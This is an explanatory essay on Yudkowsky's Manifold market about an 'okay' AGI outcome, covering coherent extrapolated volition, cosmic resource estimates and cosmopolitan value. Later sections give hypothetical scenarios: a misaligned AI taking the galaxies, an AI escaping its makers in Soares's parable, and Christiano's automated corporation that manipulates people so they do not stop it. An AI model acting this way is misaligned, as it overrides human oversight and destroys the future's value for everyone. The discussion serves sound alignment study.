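# What counts as a good enough outcome from AI: defining "okay" as a share of the best attainable future

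## The definition and where it comes from

An "okay" outcome from artificial general intelligence falls short of the best possible future but is still good enough to count as success. The term has a fairly exact meaning in *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a forecasting question on Manifold by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer known for his warnings about AI. Manifold is a website where users write questions and bet play money on the answers. To count as okay, a future must achieve "at least 20% of the maximum attainable cosmopolitan value" and be one in which "existing humans don't suffer death or any other awful fates". The maximum is the value that would come of "a positive Singularity (a la full Coherent Extrapolated Volition done correctly)".

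The definition has four parts. First, an outcome must reach at least 20% of an ideal to count as good enough. Second, Yudkowsky defines that ideal as the future that would follow if a superhuman AI carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Third, the percentage measures cosmopolitan value, meaning value from a standpoint that cares about all beings that matter, including strange and non-human ones. Fourth, a separate condition concerns people alive now. A future that began with their deaths would fail even if it reached 90% of the ideal.

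### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence would far outdo the best human minds in practically every field, and AGI might lead there quickly because an AGI could itself design better AI. The Singularity is an older name for the transition to superintelligence, after which machine intelligence would change the world faster than people could foresee. Misaligned AI has goals other than those its makers, or people in general, want it to pursue. A misaligned superintelligence might take control of the future and use it for something worthless.

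An existential catastrophe is extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a good future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use the term for a future with a value near zero. A future with 10% of the attainable value misses Yudkowsky's threshold for "okay" but is not a catastrophe in that sense, because its value is well above zero.

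What future is attainable depends partly on how much of the universe we can reach. Space is expanding at an increasing rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the more distant galaxies. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now within the observable universe, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, so 10^22 is a fair middle figure. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2005), in *A Map of the Universe*, estimated that Earth's radio signals will pass about 2 × 10^21 stars in total, which is near the low end of Ord's range.

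These figures are upper limits on what a civilisation from Earth could affect. If its ships travelled at only a tenth of the speed of light, it would reach a thousandth as much matter. Ord's calculation also assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy keeps the expansion accelerating. If value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well, an okay outcome, at 20% of the best attainable future, needs the equivalent of four billion galaxies in ideal use.

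Delay loses less of the reachable universe than one might guess from such numbers. About three galaxies slip out of reach every year, which is one part in five billion of the total. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would forfeit about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. In one of the answers in Yudkowsky's market, the present civilisation crashes before AGI and a wiser one rises later. He lets this count as okay even if many people now alive die. A trader on Manifold dismissed that answer, arguing that waiting for the restart would lose too much of the reachable universe for the outcome to get to 20%. On Ord's figures the objection fails by a wide margin, since even a restart that took ten million years would lose only about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies.

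### What traders bet on

The full question is what the reason will be if AGI has an okay outcome. Traders were already betting on it in 2023. Yudkowsky took the format from another user's market about surviving AGI, changed the options, and wrote fifteen candidate explanations, lettered A to O. A catch-all answer covers something wonderful that the list leaves out.

Each price in this Manifold market is a probability conditional on an okay outcome. The prices divide the good cases among the explanations but don't measure how likely a good case is. A pessimist who gives an okay outcome a 5% chance and an optimist who gives it 80% can both accept a price of 19% for the same explanation. The pessimist then thinks there is about a 1% chance that the explanation comes true, and the optimist about 15%. Yudkowsky is a pessimist. His essay *AGI Ruin* is a long list of "reasons why AGI will kill you",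 and he wrote the fifteen explanations without expecting any of them to come true.

Several of the answers concern alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. Here are the main ones, shortened, with their prices at two dates.

| Explanation for an okay outcome | Second half of 2025 (559 traders) | By February 2026 (593 traders) |
|---|---|---|
| J. Something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being kind and generous | 17% | 19% |
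| I. Progress is gradual enough that lessons from earlier systems carry over before any problem becomes fatal | 8% | 18% |
| Something wonderful that no listed answer describes | 8% | 16% |
| C. Alignment by ordinary methods is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 15% | 9% |
| M. People get AI to do the alignment research, and this works | 13% | 9% |
| K. Somebody discovers a new kind of AI that is much easier to align | 9% | 6% |
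| B. Humanity delays AI and solves alignment by a tremendous effort | 5% | 6% |
| A. Worldwide coordination holds off AGI until people have enhanced their own minds or found another way through | 7% | 3% |
| E. An AI that nobody could align happens to want a universe full of cheerful life | 3% | 1.3% |

The leading answers mostly describe worlds where the problem is fairly tractable. Answers involving heroic delay or worldwide coordination rank lower, but that is little evidence about whether delay would be wise. A trader who thinks governments will never try coordination should price it low, even if they think it would work very well.

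The market's prices are not very reliable. Between the two dates in the table, the price of answer I more than doubled, while answer C fell from 15% to 9%. A small duplicate of the market on Manifold, with 13 traders, had a different leader, answer K at 20%. A single trader can also move a price a long way. One described pushing E from 1% to 8% on the theory that the ideal future might be such a natural goal that many kinds of superintelligence would adopt it, but added that the point was mostly irrelevant to decisions. Traders who push a price too far normally lose money when the question resolves, but this market can't pay out until someone is in a position to judge that an okay outcome has happened. One user advised another to sell and put the money on "things that resolve sooner".

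The form of the question also causes problems. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) described the general difficulty using a market on the OpenAI leadership crisis, where users had added answers that barely differed, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", until the prices were uninformative. Yudkowsky tried a version of his own question with answers from users. At one point, the leading entries on Manifold were a "truth economy" promoted by a trader named Krantz, at 15%, and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", at 14%.

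His fixed list avoids this, but its items overlap. AI might progress gradually and also do useful alignment research, in which case both I and M could count as the reason. A later market, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*, keeps his definition but replaces the stories with tags by Rob Bensinger, more than one of which can be true. Its 25 traders put "Brakes hit" at 52%, "Huge alignment effort" at 49% and "Alignment relatively easy" at 41%. In the table, by contrast, the stories of delay and great effort have low prices. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since a tag only has to be true, while a story has to be the best explanation. The small number of traders may also account for part of it.

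### The warning about long lists

Yudkowsky attached a warning to the market that people assign a higher total probability to a category when it is split into many named subcategories and the alternative is left whole. He calls this the mirror image of the "multiple stage fallacy", which makes an event look nearly impossible by breaking it into a long chain of supposedly necessary steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, and a reader may accept that result without asking whether every step was necessary, or whether success at one makes success at the next more likely.

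The opposite error comes from adding probabilities. Suppose someone would put the chance of an okay outcome at 20% if asked directly. If the same person sees fifteen separate stories of how it could happen and gives each one 4%, the total is 60%. Each story sounds possible and is too short to include the reasons against it, so the reader has fifteen chances to be too generous. "Everything goes wrong" is listed only once, although it also covers many different stories. An earlier list of answers on Manifold included a parody of this error, trading at 3%, in which reality is so impressed by a long list of good outcomes that it gives them more probability.

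One trader replied that the warning applies equally to arguments for doom, which have no more effect on what actually happens. It is just as easy to list many bad endings. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes a companion question that assumes the opposite, that AI kills everyone, and lets traders bet on the method. A slow squeeze through control of resources led, ahead of an engineered pandemic. Someone who studied only that list would presumably become more pessimistic without learning anything new about the odds.

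The bias can have less effect within Yudkowsky's market, because the prices have to add up to 100% however many explanations are listed. It could still shift probability from the catch-all answer to the explanations that happen to be described vividly. The larger danger is that a reader will take the list as an argument that things will probably be fine.

### Why a forecaster has to draw a line

The future could have almost any value, from worse than nothing to superb. A yes-or-no forecast needs a threshold somewhere in that range, and people who don't state one have usually assumed one. Two people may agree that there is "a 30% chance AI goes well" when one means that humanity survives and the other means that it flourishes across the galaxies.

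People have set the threshold in very different places. In a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) and Yudkowsky, it was survival. Caplan paid $100 at the start, because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the threshold much higher. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, and "near-best" if it has at least 90%. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Yudkowsky chose 20% based on personal judgement, and one trader on his market called it "ridiculously, insanely high".

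No such cutoff marks a jump in value. Moorhouse and MacAskill explicitly say that going from 10% to 20% on their scale is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%. A future at 19% is nearly as good as one at 21%, even though a bet on an okay outcome would win only in the second. The cutoff makes a question answerable, but it also treats some very unequal futures alike.

Two futures in which humanity survives can be very unequal in value. In the first, a superintelligence takes nearly all of the reachable universe and fills it with things of no value, but leaves people the solar system and treats them kindly. They build what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live in peace, nature is restored, and everyone is free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. In the second, people on Earth live equally well, but their civilisation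 also settles half of the reachable galaxies and gets from them half of the value that the ideal future would have got.

Someone alive today could live through either future and notice no difference at home, and both futures meet the floor. But if value grows in proportion to resources, the civilisation that spread achieves 25% of the maximum and is okay, while the one that stayed at home falls far short. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, on this view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would get about one part in 20 billion of the maximum, and the solar system has just one of that galaxy's hundreds of billions of stars. On a view that sets a low upper limit to value, common-sense utopia might easily count as okay. Caplan would collect his $200 in either future, but only the future where civilisation spread would count as okay in Yudkowsky's market.

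## The ideal outcome used as the measure: coherent extrapolated volition

Saying that a future achieves 25% of the maximum requires knowing what the maximum is. Yudkowsky took his from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal he had made almost twenty years before he wrote the market. In it, he asked what a superintelligence should do if its makers could get it to do anything they chose. He answered that it should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that.

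A person's volition, in this sense, can differ from their decision. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Someone who knows that the diamond is in box B doesn't help Fred by handing him box A. Fred's volition is box B, even though he decided on box A.

Most questions are harder. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and is asked how to write the code of a superintelligence. Fred would need years of learning before he could answer, and he might write different programs depending on how he learned. CEV therefore needs a definite method for getting from the actual Fred to the Fred who could answer.

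### How the extrapolation works

Each phrase in the definition describes one change to people. Knowing more corrects mistakes of fact, as with the boxes. Thinking faster, which includes thinking better, adds the conclusions people would reach with more time. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week of thought.

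The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" deals with conflicts inside a person. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, whom he hates. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he did, the plan would horrify him, so his volition doesn't include the killing. The phrase "grown up farther together" accounts for other people's influence. We form many of our values by arguing with and influencing one another, so the AI has to model those interactions as well as what each of us would conclude alone.

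Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred might end up wanting any of several things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He would agree about box B at once, but a wish he reached after a thousand years of growth might mean nothing to him now.

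Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because the strength of a wish counts. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a fair reason to stop anyone from destroying it but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. Where wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open. If they are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop visibly and safely rather than guess.

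Yudkowsky partly changed his mind two days after writing this, and said so in the published version. He thought such demanding rules about agreement might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He meant CEV as a starting point. Its first task is to find out what arrangement people would want, which could be a different kind of AI, a constitution or no AI at all. The top of Yudkowsky's scale is therefore the whole future that would follow from running CEV, which the AI may not govern.

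### An example with ten people

Ten people share an island with a marsh on it, and a superintelligence offers to help them. Six want it to drain the marsh because they believe bad air from the marsh gives them fever. The other four love the marsh and want to keep it. If they voted, the marsh would be drained. The fever actually comes from a parasite, which the AI can wipe out without touching the marsh. If all ten knew this, the six would lose their reason for draining the marsh, and everyone would want the same thing. So the AI wipes out the parasite, although nobody has asked for that or even heard of parasites.

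The islanders also disagree about noise. Five want a festival every night and five want quiet. Each side understands the other perfectly, has heard every argument and would still want what it wants now. Their wishes don't cohere, so the AI leaves them to settle it themselves.

Six islanders would mildly enjoy shooting the birds, though they feel uneasy about it. Another finds the idea horrible, and still would after any amount of reflection. Under the 2004 rules, that one strong wish could outweigh the six weak ones. In the ideal future for this island, there is no fever, the marsh is full of birds, and the islanders are still arguing about festivals.

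### Why the definition names a procedure

Yudkowsky could not describe the best future, because nobody knows what it contains. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* is a later article on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to write. It mentions the philosopher William Frankena's list of more than 25 things that are good in themselves, which surely leaves some out. The article suggests that a superintelligence given the ancient Greeks' ideals would have pursued glorious deaths in battle. We have no particular reason to think that our list would look much better to our descendants.

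People can also agree on a procedure before they know its answer. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can accept the same experiment to settle it. Similarly, a religious conservative and a utilitarian could both accept CEV, each expecting to be proved right. This is useful for a forecasting question because traders with very different values can bet on the same thing.

But each trader then has to guess both what will happen and what humanity would want after ideal reflection. Two traders who expect exactly the same events may still disagree about whether those events would amount to 20% of the best attainable future, and the market price doesn't show whether traders disagree about what will happen or about what humanity would want.

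### Extrapolated wishes may not agree

Many critics doubt that better-informed people would want the same things. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that CEV treats all moral disagreement as caused by misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our best selves would reject. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, doesn't assume that flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that human values may keep changing.

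The first of these objections goes too far. Yudkowsky explicitly allowed that there may be nothing humanity "wants" in the relevant sense, and he insisted that the AI must not force an answer. He also gave reasons to expect some agreement. Many disputes rest on errors of fact or reasoning, or on motives that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people who cared about everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. Arbital's article gives a more modest example, in which nearly everyone might want not to be killed by an AI that turns the world into paperclips, but they never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the world from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with people's choice of toppings. If an extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, the most likely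 explanation would be that somebody had set it up badly.

This reply defends CEV well as a plan for an AI, but less well as a measure. A measure has to put a value on whatever happens, including the disputed matters that an AI could leave alone, and these could involve most of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on some environmentalist views the best use of the galaxies may be as an eternal nature reserve, while on other views such a reserve would be the loss of nearly everything worth having.

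Suppose half of humanity would still hold each view after full reflection, and the two sides divided the galaxies equally. If value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies, each side would get about half of what it considers the maximum. A future with 20% of the value of this compromise would be worth only about 10% of the best future by either side's standards. The measure would still work, but it would show how far a future falls short of the best available compromise.

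The compromise might also not be unique. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try a few reasonable versions of the procedure if the first produced no coherent answer. He also accepted that different sound starting points might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own criterion, and he didn't much mind which one humanity got. The builders of an AI could reasonably take that attitude, but a trader has more reason to care which endpoint is used, because it determines what 20% refers to.

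### Who is included, and with what weight

Arbital's version extrapolates the wishes of every human now alive and gives each person the same weight. It includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, but leaves out animals, the dead, future generations and aliens. The procedural argument for leaving them out is that wrongly excluding a group is easier to correct than wrongly including one. If living people would conclude on reflection that animals deserve a say, their extrapolated wishes can give animals one. But if the programmers wrongly included animals from the start, the animals' own extrapolated wishes might prevent anyone from undoing the mistake.

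The article also calls "everyone alive" a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. A commenter on Arbital disagreed, arguing that one could just as well give weight to everybody who has ever lived, to future generations, or to people in proportion to their current influence. Equal weights also seemed to the commenter a strange way to avoid conflict, because they would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation a project needs.

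Rob Bensinger, who wrote the tags for the later version of Yudkowsky's market, defends equal weights. He argues that they are simple and less likely than other schemes to cause controversy. They also needn't be final, because an extrapolation that started with equal weights could result in a switch to a more sophisticated weighting. Bensinger doesn't expect much to depend on the choice. He predicts that an extrapolation of his brain alone would give the same ultimate answers as one of all human brains, because he would want to take everyone else into account, and the universe has so many resources that satisfying his selfish desires would use almost none of them.

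That is plausible for wishes about one's own life. The commenter on Arbital accepted this but pointed out that many people also care about the world at large. Those wishes can conflict however abundant resources are. Someone who wants every galaxy left wild won't be satisfied with a large share of them. Equal weights seem a reasonable default. But Bensinger's prediction depends on people's larger ideals converging, which abundance doesn't guarantee.

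The worst case is a selfish majority. Yudkowsky imagined that 80% of people, even after extrapolation, care nothing for fairness. They might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, since the rule would harm none of the voters. He called this a real possibility but refused to rule it out in advance, because he thought programmers who fixed the result would in effect be taking over the world. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who would review the outcome and could only approve or reject it.

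Arbital's article proposes a more elaborate check. The extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors would be used to approve or reject the result for all humanity. If the result were rejected, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everybody else if given unchecked power.

Small minorities could also be dangerous, depending on how the AI combined people's wishes. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to a scheme in which people bargain over the future and a random person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, the others face a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of -100, for an expected value of -0.01. They would do better to give the 1% the entire future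 in exchange for a promise not to create the hell.

A future in which torture is legal clearly shouldn't be the top of a scale of value. The words "done correctly" in Yudkowsky's definition presumably exclude it. But then we are relying on our own judgement that such a result can't be correct, so the procedure alone doesn't define the ideal.

### Nobody can compute the measure

*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations, objects that using CEV requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation and that nobody can check the output today. It recommends starting with properties people can already test, such as accuracy and competence.

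A quantity can be real and well defined even if nobody can measure it. The reachable universe contains a definite number of stars, although estimates vary by a factor of a hundred. Yudkowsky similarly hoped to define CEV so that its output would be a matter of fact, which an AI could estimate like any other. It might be 99% confident, for example, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposal after a perfect extrapolation. He thought this precision had a limit, because a simulation detailed enough to predict someone perfectly might itself be a conscious person, and banning such simulations could make the estimates less accurate or even biased.

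An approximate answer is often enough to tell whether a future is okay. If an AI kills everyone and fills the galaxies with paperclips, the future is worth close to nothing on any believable extrapolation. If people live well and freely, grow wiser and settle most of the reachable universe, the future could easily be okay. Futures between these extremes are harder to judge. For example, a happy civilisation might settle a third of the galaxies but ban some experience that people would, on reflection, have valued above everything else. That future might be worth 30% of the best attainable one, or 3%. Perhaps only a superintelligence could say which, and if people doubted that it shared their values, its verdict would be weak evidence.

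This counts heavily against using the definition to settle bets. It matters less for deciding what to work on, because most disagreement about AI is over whether the future will be near the bottom of the scale or well above it.

### The process might miss what is best

CEV is meant to identify what people would want, which might differ from the best possible future. If CEV led to a future worth half as much as the best possible one, an outcome that just reached the 20% threshold would have only 10% of the value that was possible.

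Some of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 supports this worry. He said that a CEV has "no moral authority", and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He also guessed that people would want it to satisfice, which means choosing something good enough for the range of things humanity might want instead of searching for the optimum. It would give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to us. Such limited help seems an odd choice for the top of a scale of outcomes. In Arbital's article, by contrast, CEV is the literally optimal thing to do with a superintelligence, for anyone who can align it perfectly.

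The two descriptions are consistent if the score applies to the entire future. First aid would be only the start of that future, and most of the value would come from what people did after they had grown wiser. They might well do better by making their own choices than by receiving the results from an AI.

Another, more philosophical reply, given in Arbital's article, is that when Fred asks what is right, he is asking what he would want if he had complete information, had weighed every argument, and understood and controlled himself perfectly. If "right" means this, a perfect extrapolation of Fred can't miss what is right by Fred's standards. A moral realist, who believes that facts about value hold whatever anyone thinks, needn't accept this. Yudkowsky answered that the extrapolation would follow any moral argument that would convince every human who listened with an open mind.

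This covers any moral truth that people could come to accept, but not truths that human minds would reject even after perfect reflection. If such truths exist, CEV falls short of the maximum, though no human forecaster could allow for them. A more practical difficulty is that "done correctly" can excuse any failure. If every flawed version of CEV counts as done wrong, no counterexample can refute the definition, but it then amounts to little more than the claim that the best future is the one produced by a process that finds the best future.

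### From what date is the maximum attainable?

What humanity can attain shrinks as it makes irreversible mistakes, so the maximum must be measured as of a fixed date. Suppose the best future possible today is worth 100 units. An AI accident then permanently ruins half of the reachable universe, and the survivors get 15 units from the rest. That is 15% of the original maximum, which isn't okay. If we recalculated the maximum after the accident, it would be 50 units, and the same future would count as okay at 30%.

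Yudkowsky's question only makes sense if the maximum is the best future that was attainable before AGI determined the outcome. If the maximum were recalculated as options disappeared, almost any outcome could score well. For example, if an AI permanently confined humanity to the solar system and people made perfect use of it, they would score 100%, having achieved everything still attainable. By the end of history no alternatives would remain, so every future would score 100%.

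Moorhouse and MacAskill had the same problem with their best feasible future, the one at the 99.99th percentile, which would be about the best of ten thousand equally likely futures. People's estimates of what is likely change as they learn more and as the world gets better or worse. *Better Futures*, an essay series (MacAskill 2025), gives the full definition, which uses the single probability distribution of an observer who knows far more than we do but still can't predict the outcomes of chaotic processes, so the value at the top of the scale stays fixed even if humanity's prospects later change.

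The fixed scale also captures improvements that a moving scale would miss. Suppose a typical future is worth 10 units, the best feasible one is worth 100, and some reform doubles the value of every possible future. The typical future's score rises from 10% to 20% on the fixed scale, but stays at 10% on a moving scale because the best feasible future is now worth 200.

Forethought's measure differs from Yudkowsky's in two other ways. First, it depends on how likely outcomes are, whereas Yudkowsky's ideal assumes that CEV succeeds, however unlikely that is. If even the well-informed observer gave full success less than one chance in ten thousand, the best feasible future might be much worse than Yudkowsky's ideal, and 20% of it would be easier to reach. Second, Forethought's measure doesn't settle which values are right. It gives a separate maximum for each moral view, while CEV is supposed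 to produce one for everybody. MacAskill suggests that readers who doubt that there are objective moral facts can think instead of the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection, which is also a form of extrapolation, but done separately for each person.

### What a delay of some decades costs

The exact year has far less effect on the maximum. Ord estimates the yearly loss at one part in five billion. Each year of delay takes about one light year off the 16.5-billion-light-year radius of the reachable universe, and a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, so the loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion. Fifty years of delay would lose about one part in a hundred million, so a future that would have reached exactly 20% of the maximum would reach 19.9999998%.

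The loss would be larger if other civilisations were also expanding and kept whatever they reached first. If the nearest were typically a billion light years away and everyone travelled at close to the speed of light, a one-year delay would mean losing about one part in 300 million, and a fifty-year delay still only about one part in six million.

Even a short delay can look terrible in absolute terms. In a 2003 paper on what he called astronomical waste, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that if computers powered by the stars could run human minds, every second of delay in settling our local supercluster would forfeit about 10^29 potential lives. The reference entry *astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase to mean the loss from failed expansion rather than from delay. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because reducing existential risk by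 one percentage point would outweigh a delay of over ten million years. On Ord's figures the case for waiting is even stronger, since it takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable universe. A fifty-year pause that made an existential catastrophe one percentage point less likely would gain about a million times as much of the future as it lost.

Setting the maximum in 2073 rather than 2023 therefore barely changes the number of galaxies, but setting it after a misaligned AI takes control rather than before makes a large difference. The fifty-year delay would matter most to people alive now, many of whom would die of old age while waiting.

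## Which beings and lives count: cosmopolitan value

On Yudkowsky's scale, a galaxy counts only if something valuable happens in it, so a future's score depends on which beings and lives have value. In *Cosmopolitan value*, an article on Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) first explains the cosmopolitan standpoint through his own theory of ethics, as including everything we would come to value after ideal reflection. An alien civilisation might look bizarre to us and contain few events we know how to appreciate. If we really understood it, we might find the aliens' galaxy worth as much as our own.

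He also gives an explanation that doesn't depend on any ethical theory. People have often found strangers' customs repugnant or confusing, and only later noticed the good things in those strangers' lives. A cosmopolitan learns from this history and accepts in advance that other beings may have valuable lives, even when the value is hard to see.

Philosophers usually use "cosmopolitan" more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism*, the core idea is that all human beings belong, or could belong, to a single community. A cosmopolitan in that sense cares about foreigners as well as fellow citizens, while Yudkowsky's cosmopolitan also cares about aliens and conscious software.

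### Neither humans only nor anything goes

Yudkowsky's definition uses a cosmopolitan measure of value, which doesn't count only humans. Some people do care only about humans, and listeners often suspect this of anyone who says AI should share "our values". Suppose a trillion people live wonderfully because a thousand trillion conscious machines serve them in misery. On a cosmopolitan measure, this future could easily be worse than an empty universe, though someone who counted only humans would call it superb.

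Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI that deserves moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating it and building AI that threatens humanity. For example, confining and retraining an AI to protect humans might wrong it if it has interests of its own.

A broad-minded person need not welcome whatever an AI wants. Yudkowsky's standard counterexample is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He would be glad to see a weird civilisation of non-organic beings enjoying their lives in ways he couldn't follow. But he predicts that anyone who saw what the paperclip maker did with the galaxies, and really understood it, would be horrified. He therefore thinks his dispute with people who would let AIs go their own way is about what would happen if they did, since both sides may care equally about strange minds.

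Nate Soares, a researcher and longtime colleague of Yudkowsky, gave a harder example in a 2022 essay that Rob Bensinger helped write. Humanity meets a species of ant-people who are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a gentle species without advanced technology. A cosmopolitan cares about both species and tries to bargain for the Fuzzies' safety, but shouldn't care less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with neighbours who don't care about them at all.

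Soares doesn't think fairness to aliens requires equal shares either. If humanity could reach three times as many stars as an alien neighbour, it could make the shares equal by giving away a third of its stars. He guesses that this would usually be a mistake, because humans would probably create more value with those stars, even by a standard that takes the aliens' interests seriously.

The essay *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* distinguishes despotic from cosmopolitan agents by who gets power over the future. A despotic agent that takes over the universe uses it to satisfy its own desires. A cosmopolitan agent satisfies the desires of everything that ought to have some power to steer the future, and will spend resources on things it dislikes because somebody else likes them. This definition leaves open which beings ought to have that power, so we can't use it alone to decide whether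 the paperclip maker deserves a galaxy of its own.

### The argument that it doesn't arise by default

Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, agrees with many of his opponents that a future full of artificial or alien minds, having their own sort of fun in ways he might struggle to understand, would be a win. But he argues that an AI won't care about all these beings unless somebody works out how to make it care.

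His next premise is that this judgement itself expresses human values. People have selfish desires, such as a taste for vanilla ice cream, and generous ones, such as the wish that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds should get whatever satisfies them. The generous wishes extend to many more beings, but that doesn't make them compelling to every possible mind.

Caring about someone also doesn't make them care about you. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which humans spread through space and meet the drones of an ant queen. The humans wish the queen well, but she wants them dead. Her drones explain that they would gladly kill everyone but will trade because the humans are too strong. When the humans protest that all feeling creatures surely respect one another, the drones reply that this is a human idea.

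He also denies that a complicated mind must have worthwhile goals. In a second parable, an AI escapes its makers and turns the stars into machinery for staging puppet shows. No two shows are alike, so the result is very complex, but nobody watches the shows and the AI doesn't enjoy them.

The last premise is that minds can want a huge range of futures, and that we would value only a small part of that range. Unless someone guides an AI's goals toward that part, the AI will probably pursue a future outside it. Yudkowsky calls this the fragility of cosmopolitan value. He claims that agents with random goals wouldn't achieve even a tiny fraction of the attainable value, however generously we judged the results. That would put their futures far below the 20% that an okay outcome needs.

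The premises about human values are hard to deny, and they are enough to support the claim in the essay's title. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Soares about much else, called that claim trivially true when taken literally. The further inference that the future would be worthless is weaker, because developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, rather than choosing their goals at random. One reader of Soares's essay suggested that humans became cosmopolitan because they evolved in settings where helping others benefited the helper. If so, training AIs in groups where cooperation is rewarded might have a similar effect.

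Another reader pointed out that an AI can understand generous values perfectly without holding them. That is a good reason not to infer an AI's values from its knowledge, but it doesn't show that AIs usually fail to hold the generous values they understand. A third reader accepted that giving an AI cosmopolitan values takes some effort, but thought it might not take much. Soares replied that he hadn't meant to argue otherwise in this essay, though he thinks humanity isn't on track to build AIs that have those values.

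Another criticism, from the economist Robin Hanson, is that people who warn about AI treat AIs as an alien "other" and want too much say over the values that steer the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible, but he thinks Hanson has noticed something that should make us uncomfortable. He thinks the idea that value is fragile makes the discomfort worse, because if nearly all values except ours lead to ruin, we can safely leave little for other minds to decide.

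Soares and Bensinger answer that people can't judge futures by a standard unconnected to anything in their own heads. Even someone who complains that human values are flawed must appeal to some other human value. A human can prefer that the future not favour humans, just as a citizen can prefer that his country not put itself first.

Not just any human's preferences would do, however. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it far from obvious that we should align AI with human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. An AI aligned with a sadist might still produce a future worth less than nothing. So alignment is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for cosmopolitan value.

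### Could an unaligned AI civilisation be worth having?

Christiano took up this last possibility in 2018, asking which unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning AIs that it would be reasonable to hand the universe to. An AI would pass his test if he would rather hand it control than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing and an aligned AI would achieve the full ideal, a good successor must be worth at least 90% of the ideal. Yudkowsky's threshold is far lower, so an AI civilisation worth 30% would fail Christiano's test but have enough cosmopolitan value to be okay, provided that it didn't kill the people alive now.

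Christiano found it plausible that some unaligned AIs would pass. The golden rule appealed to him, and he thought that a decent civilisation might hand its planet to a strange but kind one rather than take a serious risk of ruin. His example, which he admitted was wildly impractical, was to simulate the evolution of life until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. If tests showed that its members would make the same offer to others in our position, we could give them control. If every kind civilisation did this, they would in effect swap planets, which he thought much better than each running a 10% risk of extinction.

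Christiano was much less confident about the AIs that companies would actually build. He thought a corporation was as good a comparison for AI as the one often used by people who expect to be happy with whatever AI does, which is a child who grows up and makes art that puzzles its parents. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some distorted remnant of profit. It might be so good at looking sympathetic that anyone who wanted to stop it would seem cruel. He warned that an AI may have experiences that make it wrong to mistreat it and still do nothing worthwhile with the galaxies.

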